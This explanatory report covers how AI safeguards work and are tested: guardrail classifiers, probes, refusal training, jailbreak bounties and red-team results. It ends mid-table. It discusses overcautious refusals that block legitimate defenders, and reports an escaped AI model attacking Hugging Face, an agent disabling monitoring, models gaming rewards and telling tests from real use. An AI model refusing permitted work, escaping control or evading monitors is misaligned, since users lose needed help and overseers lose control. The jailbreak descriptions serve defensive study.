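# Add-on safety layers as a stopgap while AI models are rebuilt from the training objective up

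## What is the difference between adding safety to a model and building it in?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Some of those abilities are dangerous if misused, and some models behave in ways their makers did not intend. Developers can reduce the danger in two ways. They can add protections to the finished model without retraining it, such as a second model that screens the conversation, a restriction in the surrounding software, or an adjustment to the model's internal calculations. These protections are called add-on layers. Or developers can train the model differently, so that the finished product lacks some dangerous knowledge or is less likely to do harm.

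Adding a safety layer is much cheaper and faster than building safety in, because a company can fit the layer to a model that is already in use. Training a leading model from scratch takes weeks or months and requires resources that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. This suggests using add-on layers now and training models differently once somebody has worked out how. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018 and is scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, proposes this sequence.

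### From raw text to a product

A good safeguard blocks a request for a recipe for mustard gas, a chemical weapon, but allows a request for a recipe for mustard. This pair of requests helps to tell the possible safeguards apart. It comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, a description of screening software by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

Developers begin by collecting an immense number of documents from across the internet. They delete duplicates and junk, and can also delete documents that teach something dangerous. If they removed every page on the synthesis of mustard gas, the model would have no recipe to repeat, though it might still work out parts of one from general chemistry. The filter would need to judge pages by their meaning, since deleting every page that contains the word "mustard" would remove cookbooks too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point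 out, in an *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards, that it is difficult to catch every harmful passage in datasets of this size. They add that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to build weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

The next stage is pretraining. The model is a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The quantity that training raises or lowers is called the training objective. Pretraining usually lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. For a single token,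 −log p is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9.

The formula favours whatever people were likely to write, even if it is false or dangerous, so some researchers want to change the objective itself. Bengio's proposed system, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate whether statements are true instead of imitating the people who made them. Such a system might well learn the chemistry of mustard gas, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that it would also estimate the probability that an answer leads to harm, and withhold the answer if that probability passed a threshold. He thinks society should choose the threshold.

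A pretrained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a usable one. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. During this stage, developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it when it declines them. The model then declines to explain how to make mustard gas, but its weights may still hold everything it learned in pretraining.

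Refusal training can also make a model too cautious. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) defines *false refusal* as an overly cautious model's mistaken rejection of a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but contains a violent verb and the name of an animal. Training a model harder to reject harmful requests may also make it reject harmless ones that resemble them, such as a cook's request for mustard. The term applies equally to add-on filters that make the same mistake.

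A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but developers can still work with its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as intermediate results when processing each token. A probe is a small classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that reads the activations without altering them. It might detect a pattern that tends to accompany harmful requests and flag the mustard gas question before the model has written a word. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all of a model's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a pattern that makes refusal more likely. The more closely that pattern follows the word "mustard" rather than danger, the more likely the model is to refuse the cook's question too.

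The remaining safeguards sit in the software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A developer can add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that reads prompts, answers or both and flags those that break a policy. It could block the mustard gas request before it reaches the model or the recipe before it reaches the user, and with a well-written policy it would still allow the cook's request. Other system-level safeguards can route chemistry questions to a weaker model, limit the tools a model may use, or look across many requests for a user who is collecting a dangerous recipe in harmless-looking pieces. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, developers can also restrict access to files and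 the internet, or require a person to confirm a plan before the agent acts on it.

Refusal training falls between add-on and built-in safety. It changes the model's weights, which no add-on layer does, but only after pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training methods as reshaping a model's surface behaviour. It cites evidence that the effect often reaches only the first few tokens of an answer, and that later training on a different, harmless task can erode it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues instead put safety material in the pretraining text. They rewrite harmful passages to explain why the content is dangerous, insert conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and tag risky text with a marker. Because examples of refusal can appear in either stage, refusal training differs from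 built-in safety largely in how early the model learns the lesson and how much of its other learning builds on it.

### How researchers measure a safeguard

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to provide help its safeguards are meant to prevent. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output. Comparing two such rates is often unsound. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that tests two jailbreak methods on one system and gets 65% for its own method and 40% for the rival. The higher rate shows that the team's method is more powerful only if both methods were tested on the same sort of requests, with the same number of tries, and judged by the same standard of success. Otherwise the comparison is like a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival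 under the old one.

The same safeguards can accurately be described as strong or weak, depending on how many attempts an attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers with ten attempts at a model got past its safeguards about half the time in 2025. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 7% success rate per attempt would be enough to produce that result, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52.

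Developers worry most about a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Building a weapon involves many questions, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak does not need a new strategy for each one. Studies define the term differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, requires answers to all eight of its target questions, in detail comparable to what an undefended model would give. A strategy that obtained seven of the eight answers would pass a 75% threshold but fail Anthropic's test. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless the reader knows which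 definition the testers used.

These measures assume an attacker who can only send inputs. *Tamper resistance* is how much further training someone who can change the weights would need to undo a safeguard. Researchers often count it in training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

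Retraining can damage a model so badly that it agrees to every request but is unable to help with any of them, so Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most a tenth. Even with this limit, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models in their main comparison. Those models had at most 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the study concentrated on safeguards that work by refusal rather than on models that lack the dangerous knowledge to begin with.

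### Who or what the safeguard has to stop

The most obvious threat is misuse by someone who wants the mustard gas recipe and can reach the model only through the chat window or a paid connection. The company runs the model on its own computers, so it can use every safeguard described above at once, and another may stop a user who gets round one. Developers call this defence in depth. It adds less protection if the layers fail on the same inputs.

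A person who holds a model's weights is in a much stronger position, because they decide what software runs with it. They can leave out the original company's guardrail classifier, usage monitoring and steering. Only the protection inside the weights remains, and they can try to train that away too. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that such open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year at the end of 2025. Weights could also leak or be stolen, although there were no known confirmed cases as of December 2025, according to the report. A company cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

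Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. This could happen to a firm that trains an open-weight model on its own customer-service records.

Bengio is most concerned that a model may pursue goals nobody chose, even with no malicious person involved. He told 80,000 Hours that both stages of present-day training can produce such goals. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who try to preserve themselves and protect others like them. Reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards successful results, can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers would reject, or to seek resources and influence because they help with almost any task. Bengio does not claim to know that current methods will fail, but he argues that even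 a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high.

The mustard test helps little here because the user's request may be innocent. Suppose somebody asks an agent to tidy up a company's servers, and the agent disables a monitoring program along the way. A filter for weapons requests would flag nothing. A useful guardrail would have to predict the consequences of each action the agent proposes, and the agent could learn from earlier rejections where the guardrail makes mistakes. Removing chemistry from the training data would not help either. Testing also becomes harder because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

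A safeguard can therefore be strong against one of these threats and nearly useless against another. Bengio's proposal, for example, aims for guarantees about what an AI does of its own accord, but he says they do not stop bad people from using the AI for bad ends.

### Bengio's two steps

Bengio described the plan to 80,000 Hours in April 2026. First, companies would add a predictor with no goals of its own to the monitors they already run around their agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block actions that scored too high. Bengio said that "the guardrail isn't the full answer" but that it "will allow more time" for the larger step of training models, including agents, from scratch on a different objective. Training an existing model further on the new objective would not provide the mathematical guarantees, though Bengio thinks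 it worth trying as a cheaper way to show that honesty improves. The guardrail should need less computing power than the agents it watches because it specialises in predicting harm. The full agent would need about as much as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford. Bengio had already named both roles, guardrail first and foundation for safe agents later, in *Introducing LawZero* in 2025. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the method would be as sound in practice as on paper, and that they think leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

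## How do guardrail classifiers and system filters work, and what do they cost?

Companies already run the kind of monitors that Bengio wants to strengthen. Anthropic has described its own, Constitutional Classifiers, in unusual detail. These guardrail classifiers screen Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They use extra computing power, and they sometimes block people who have done nothing wrong.

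### From a written policy to a working filter

A Constitutional Classifier begins as a list of rules in ordinary English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, give an example for chemical weapons. It lists acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals as harmful, and explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals as harmless. The harmless list is essential because a classifier that learned only from forbidden chemistry might flag all chemistry.

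The researchers then use language models to write a large number of labelled examples. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless questions from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate a new training set with the same process.

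The first version used two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned for this task. One read the user's prompt. The other read Claude's answer as it was generated and, after every token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore read an answer while Claude was still writing it, but the system could not retract what they had already read. The classifier also relies on the surrounding software to stop the answer when it flags one, and during one test, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after a flag.

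Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals under fixed limits on two public datasets, WildChat (real ChatGPT conversations) and OR-Bench (a test of excessive refusal). For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on WildChat conversations with several turns. Because designers largely choose the refusal rate in advance, a classifier should be judged by how many attacks it catches at that rate.

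An early prototype, designed to prioritize security, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product. For the next version, the researchers expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller model. This version increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

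### One classifier for both sides, and a cheaper one in front

An answer that mentions "the second ingredient" may look harmless to a classifier that checks it without the question. Further testing found attacks that exploited this separation to get past the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, replaces the separate question and answer classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the question first, then checks the answer together with the question as the answer is generated. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older pair because it used a larger model to check the answers.

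The researchers built a cascade instead of shrinking the classifier, because Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers catch more attacks. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. Anthropic compares this to escalating a case to a manager. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only prompts a check by the larger classifier, not a refusal.

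In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs 0.33 on every exchange and the large one adds an average of 0.1. The small classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, so any big further saving had to come from the first stage. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which made the large classifier about three times cheaper even without the cascade.

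### How the probe works

Claude computes activations for every token anyway, so a probe can reuse them at almost no cost. Like other neural networks of this kind, the model processes each token in a series of stages called layers. For token t, the researchers join the activations from all the layers into one long list, ψₜ. The probe multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

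pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here W is the list of learned weights, b is the constant, and z is the total, or score. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 3 gives 0.95, and −3 gives 0.05. For a model with 27 billion weights, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

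One odd token can produce a high score, so during training the researchers average the scores of the latest 16 tokens before converting them to a probability. Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 10. The high-scoring token alone would get a probability above 0.999, but the average score is about −2.2, which gives only 0.10. A dangerous recipe should produce high scores over many tokens, so its average would stay high. In live use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

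Labeling is a further problem, because each training exchange has a single label, though a harmful answer may open with several harmless paragraphs. If two answers shared a long introduction on the history of chemistry and only one went on to give a recipe for a weapon, an ordinary training objective would give the introduction contradictory labels, and the probe's predicted probability there would end up near 0.5. The researchers avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the smoothed score. A token that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The penalty is therefore small when the probe gives a low score to the harmless introduction of a harmful answer, but large when it gives a high score in a harmless exchange.

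In the final system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe watched every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a student's chemistry question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.33. If the classifier had given it 1 instead, the final score would have been 1.55 and the probability 0.82.

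Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each score equals the correct value plus a random error, and that the two errors have the same variance (the average squared size of an error around its mean). Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of the combined error, as a fraction of the variance for one score, is then

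0.55² + 0.45² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × ρ = 0.505 + 0.495ρ

Two copies of the same classifier make the same errors (ρ = 1), so combining them achieves nothing. If the errors are unrelated, the variance falls by almost half, and a threshold can separate harmful from harmless exchanges more cleanly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less about which attacks looked most harmful than two separate classifiers did. The probe and classifier also let fewer attacks through than the two separate classifiers, which take more compute to run.

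The cascade limits this benefit because exchanges that the probe scores low never reach the classifier. The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms and help with doubtful cases, but it cannot catch harmful exchanges that the probe missed in this way.

### What the four systems cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four successive designs. The first is Anthropic's later implementation of the original pair.

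| System | Relative extra computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 100 in the table represents the extra compute the first system needs, not the compute needed to run Claude. If that system added 23.7%, as the original version did, the last one would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a similar figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

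Refusals fell less sharply than compute use. Anthropic calls 0.05% an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but that compares it with the 0.38-point rise in the small 2025 sample. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. These comparisons are rough because the systems protected different models at different times. The 0.05% figure comes from a trial in which the classifiers scored a month of real traffic from December 2025 in the background.

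### Why most flags may fall on legitimate users

A system that flags only 0.05% of exchanges can still flag mostly legitimate users, because harmful requests may be far rarer than that. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful and the system catches 95 of them. It flags 5,000 exchanges in total, so the other 4,905 flags, or about 98%, fall on legitimate users.

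The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 1,000 exchanges were harmful and the system caught 950, 81% of its flags would still be false. In both examples, a flag is weak evidence against the person who triggered it. It can justify withholding one answer, since the system in the first example blocks only about one legitimate exchange in 2,000, but it would be a poor reason to close an account without further review.

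False refusals also affect some users more than others. A toxicologist could get them regularly, while someone who uses Claude for recipes and holiday plans may never get one. The probe made this worse when used alone, because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the final system it would escalate about 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges. Refusing all of them would be intolerable for many scientists, so the probe is usable as a first stage only because a second stage reviews what it flags.

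### Guard models that anyone can run

Anthropic keeps its classifiers private, but other developers publish guard models that people can download and attach to any model they choose. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels each token of an answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial while the model is still writing. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, describes a guard that gives its verdict in its first token and can then add an explanation if a moderator wants one. Operators of the larger version can change its policy with written instructions, without retraining it. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) uses the protected model's activations and can pass flagged content to a slower guard that reasons about it, much as Anthropic's cascade does.

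Such a guard can learn the wrong pattern and still do reasonably well in tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested an early version of its guard on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe. The guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge the question and largely ignore the answer. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data contained any safe text before the harm began, so training did little to teach the guard to detect where an answer became unsafe.

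The researchers added 106,043 examples aimed at this weakness and averaged the weights of the old and new guards. False alarms fell by 38%. The average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. The finished guard has 0.8 billion weights and takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 answers at once on one data-centre chip. Lenin and colleagues also describe simpler mistakes with words, such as guards flagging "kill the lights", or "coke" when it means the drink.

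F1 scores poorly predict what real users experience, because harmful answers are much more common in test collections than in ordinary traffic. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers could score very well in a test but would produce about 100,000 false alarms in the 10 million exchanges above.

### Sending the question to a weaker model

A guard produces a score, which the software around it uses to determine what happens next. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the software switches many requests about biology and computer security to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. The user still gets an answer, but a would-be attacker does not get the stronger model's help.

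When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions in this way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The company therefore also blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless, an area it calls a safety margin. Biology is especially hard to divide into safe and dangerous topics. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

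In August 2026, after rewriting the constitution with outside advice and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The size of the drop suggests that the first boundary had caught a lot of ordinary work. People should now have less trouble with questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker Opus 5, so Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

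Users can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious, because, according to Anthropic, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. In its help page on Fable 5, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates for computer security, even though the model can assist with routine tasks.

This also complicates independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, got refusals on nearly all its biology and security questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and the system switched to an older model partway through. Some testers counted the older model's answers in the score, and others counted them as failures. A benchmark score for Fable 5 may therefore reflect a mixture of two models, which is also what many customers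 receive.

### Watching across many requests

Each of these filters judges one conversation, or one part of it, at a time. To detect a dangerous project spread over many sessions and accounts, a company has to keep records long enough to compare them. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 for this reason, but banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier hold their data.

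Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 and opened it as a public beta in November. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that search a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. Customers can store the traffic records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but customers who store their own records pay their cloud provider for storage.

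If the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a file without any prompts or answers for the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations. She describes, as an example, an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. The monitoring can also detect an agent that goes beyond its user's wishes, for instance by breaking into an internal database, so it is relevant to Bengio's main worry as well as to misuse.

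The arrangement relies on the customer to act on the flags, which Anthropic's staff do not review. A bank has good reason to investigate if a thief is using its account or an agent is misbehaving on its servers, but a customer planning the misuse itself does not. The announcement gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, so this kind of monitoring cannot yet be compared with the classifiers.

### When the filter blocks the defenders

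People who defend computer systems have complained most loudly about false refusals in 2026. Their work looks like an attack because it involves the same material. A defender may need to take apart a malicious program, or write code that exploits a flaw to find out how serious it is.

The best-known case came in July, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team wanted to use a leading commercial model to help reconstruct the attack, which meant submitting large numbers of the attacker's real commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' guardrails blocked these requests. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords in-house.

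The intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a security test. SANS, a security-training organisation, explains that OpenAI had made the models in the test less likely to refuse requests, so the attacker had fewer restrictions than the defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders cannot have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident.

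In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, argues that most organisations would have coped worse than Hugging Face because they lack its experience with open-weight models. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep another model ready.

Safeguards also interrupt smaller jobs. In the ./techtipsy blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in his own product. Claude found one that took one line to fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished it with an open-weight model.

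Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give verified security professionals access with fewer refusals. The engineer objected to Anthropic's because applicants had to provide an identity document, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI refusals in security work, describes complaints that even verified users can get a full answer one day and a refusal to the same request the next.

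These are individual accounts, some from companies with an interest in open models or security products, and they can't be used to estimate how often defenders are blocked. But they show that guardrails can do much more harm than mildly annoying a user. They also give reason to doubt the benefit, because if a defender can finish the job with a free model from the internet, an attacker can use that model too, and the guardrail protects only against what the commercial model can do better. Bianco thinks this lead has become small in security work, but Anthropic argues for strict filters because it believes its strongest models could give attackers abilities they would not find elsewhere.

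## How well do guardrail classifiers withstand jailbreaks?

Strict filters are worth their false refusals only if attackers can't easily get around them. Companies check this by red teaming, in which people, often paid, attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its classifiers.

### The first tests, in 2025

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype Constitutional Classifiers, meaning one that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so the test shows that classifiers can be very hard to beat if their owner accepts that many refusals.

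Anthropic ran an automated test of the more practical version. It generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the attacks that worked best on models of the time and some designed to get past classifiers. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With them, 4.4% did, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Nothing else changed between the two conditions. But the prompts were fixed in advance, and a human attacker can try something else after a refusal, so the 4.4% gives little idea of how long a persistent person would need.

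A public challenge in February 2025 gave a better idea of how well classifiers withstand jailbreaks. For a week, anyone could try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four of them got through all eight questions, none before the sixth day. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It called another's borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the approach for several questions.

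Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible with finding none in 3,000. If people found them at random, about once every 3,700 hours, testers would find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to try the recipe to find out. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and use what it learned to retrain the classifiers.

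### Twenty-one serious findings

Anthropic used a similar bounty programme to compare its four successive classifier designs. Participants again faced eight questions, this time about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts a finding as "high-risk" if one attack gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the harmful detail that an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts using a standard method.

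| System | Model it protected | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

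The measured rate falls by almost three quarters from the first design to the last, but the last figure is based on a single finding. If one more participant had succeeded, the newest system's rate would have been 0.010, slightly worse than the two before it.

The Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur independently, shows how little one finding can prove. If λ is the average number of findings in a test of this size, the probability of exactly k findings is

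P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The 95% interval leaves out values of λ that would make the observed count very unlikely. For a count of one, the lower limit is the λ at which only 2.5% of tests would produce one or more findings:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

The upper limit is the λ at which only 2.5% of tests would produce one or none:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing both limits by 198 gives a range of about 0.0001 to 0.028 findings per thousand attempts. The newest system could be anywhere from somewhat weaker than the original pair of classifiers to a hundred times stronger.

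Two intervals can overlap even when one system really is better, so a direct comparison is useful too. The original pair and the newest system produced 14 findings between them, and the newest received 22% of the attempts. If the two were equally strong, each finding would have a 22% chance of being against the newest system. The probability that it would account for at most one of the 14 is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

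Luck alone would produce a result this favourable about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger that the three newer designs, as a group, beat the original. Attackers made 8 high-risk findings against them in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the original pair. If the newer and original systems were equally strong, a gap this large in the newer group's favour would occur just under 5% of the time. The counts give almost no basis for ranking the three newer designs against one another.

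These calculations probably understate the uncertainty. They treat attempts as independent, but an attacker who is making progress sends many similar prompts in a row. The protected model also changed between rounds, and Anthropic altered the questions and the bounty for the cascade.

The time attackers needed is not much more informative. Four attacks on the original pair got answers to all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system without getting all eight answers, though one of them made the only high-risk finding after 30 hours.

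Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got all eight answers past the two-stage cascade. However, a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This may matter more than any of the numbers above, because the programme measured only how well the cascade resisted the people who took part, and more capable attackers exist.

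Even a successful attacker may get a worse answer, since some jailbreaks make the model less competent. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, while applying two types of attack that had worked against the original classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This loss of competence gives some extra protection, but one attack caused a smaller loss than the other, which suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

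### Professional attackers

A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has spent two years looking for jailbreaks and helping companies fix them. By December 2025, it had broken every model it had tried. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, team member Xander Davies (2025) describes one model that took 10 minutes to break and another, released six months later, that took more than seven hours.

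Progress was uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training. It seems unlikely that the model was simply more capable in biology. Davies has some evidence against that explanation from a competition that UK AISI ran with the testing company Gray Swan, in which differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

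Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and the hours one expert team needs would not predict how long an amateur would take. The team's methods also improved over the period, so the rise in attack time from minutes to hours may understate what the defenders achieved. Davies still thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute recommends that companies also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Such patterns would probably have led OpenAI to ban an ordinary account, but the testers' accounts were exempt.

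### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Most outside testers can attack only the finished product, including its refusal training, classifiers and any other checks. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, compares products from four companies this way.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. They applied the attacks to 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

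Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in that domain, where an attack had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
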